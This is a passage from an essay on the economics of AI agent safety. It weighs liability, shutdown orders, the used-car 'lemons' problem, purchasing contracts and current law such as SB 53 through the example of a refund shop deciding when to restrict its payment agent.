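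Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that competition can also improve safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, though the mechanism is believable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic leads this "race to the top" on safety by also racing to build more powerful AI, and so pushes its rivals to do both.

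### Liability, purchasing and the law

The refund shop was better off waiting because it bore only $10,000 of a $50,000 loss. If customers could recover the other $40,000 from it, waiting would cost $136,000 again and the shop would build the permissions first. The Air Canada ruling suggests that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer, and a wrong payment seems at least as clearly its responsibility. But a customer has to notice the loss, prove it and think a claim worth the trouble, and some customers, such as one whose address has leaked, may have no financial loss to claim. If customers recover a quarter of the $40,000, the shop bears $20,000 and still does better by waiting. If they recover half, it bears $30,000 and just breaks even.

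An order to switch the agent off would have a similar effect. If the shop expected to lose two weeks of savings ($20,000) while it replaced the permissions, waiting would cost 0.8 × ($120,000 + $10,000 + $20,000) = $120,000, the same as building early.

Buyers can press suppliers for safety before anyone is harmed, but only if they can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. Anderson illustrates the difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. It has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, if buyers of refund agents can't judge safety, a supplier that spends money on it can't charge more and may be undercut by suppliers that don't.

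A purchasing contract therefore works best when it requires something the buyer can check. A buyer can see whether a payment tool has a destination field, or try to send $5,000 to a test account. "Mature governance" is much harder to check. If the payment company insisted on narrow access, every shop would have to comply, so complying would not put any shop at a disadvantage to its rivals.

The AI laws now in force mostly don't apply to the shop. California's SB 53, which Amodei's second essay links to, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It doesn't specify how a shop should restrict an agent built on another company's model, and Perez found few binding rules about stopping an agent. Amodei's proposals for future legislation, including outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improving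 AI, also concern frontier developers. For now, a shop's legal reasons to add safety controls early come mainly from ordinary liability.

Askell and colleagues warn that badly designed regulation can discourage innovation or even increase risk, and that regulators may know too little about AI to write good rules. Liability leaves companies more freedom to choose their own controls. Anderson describes how it affected cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.
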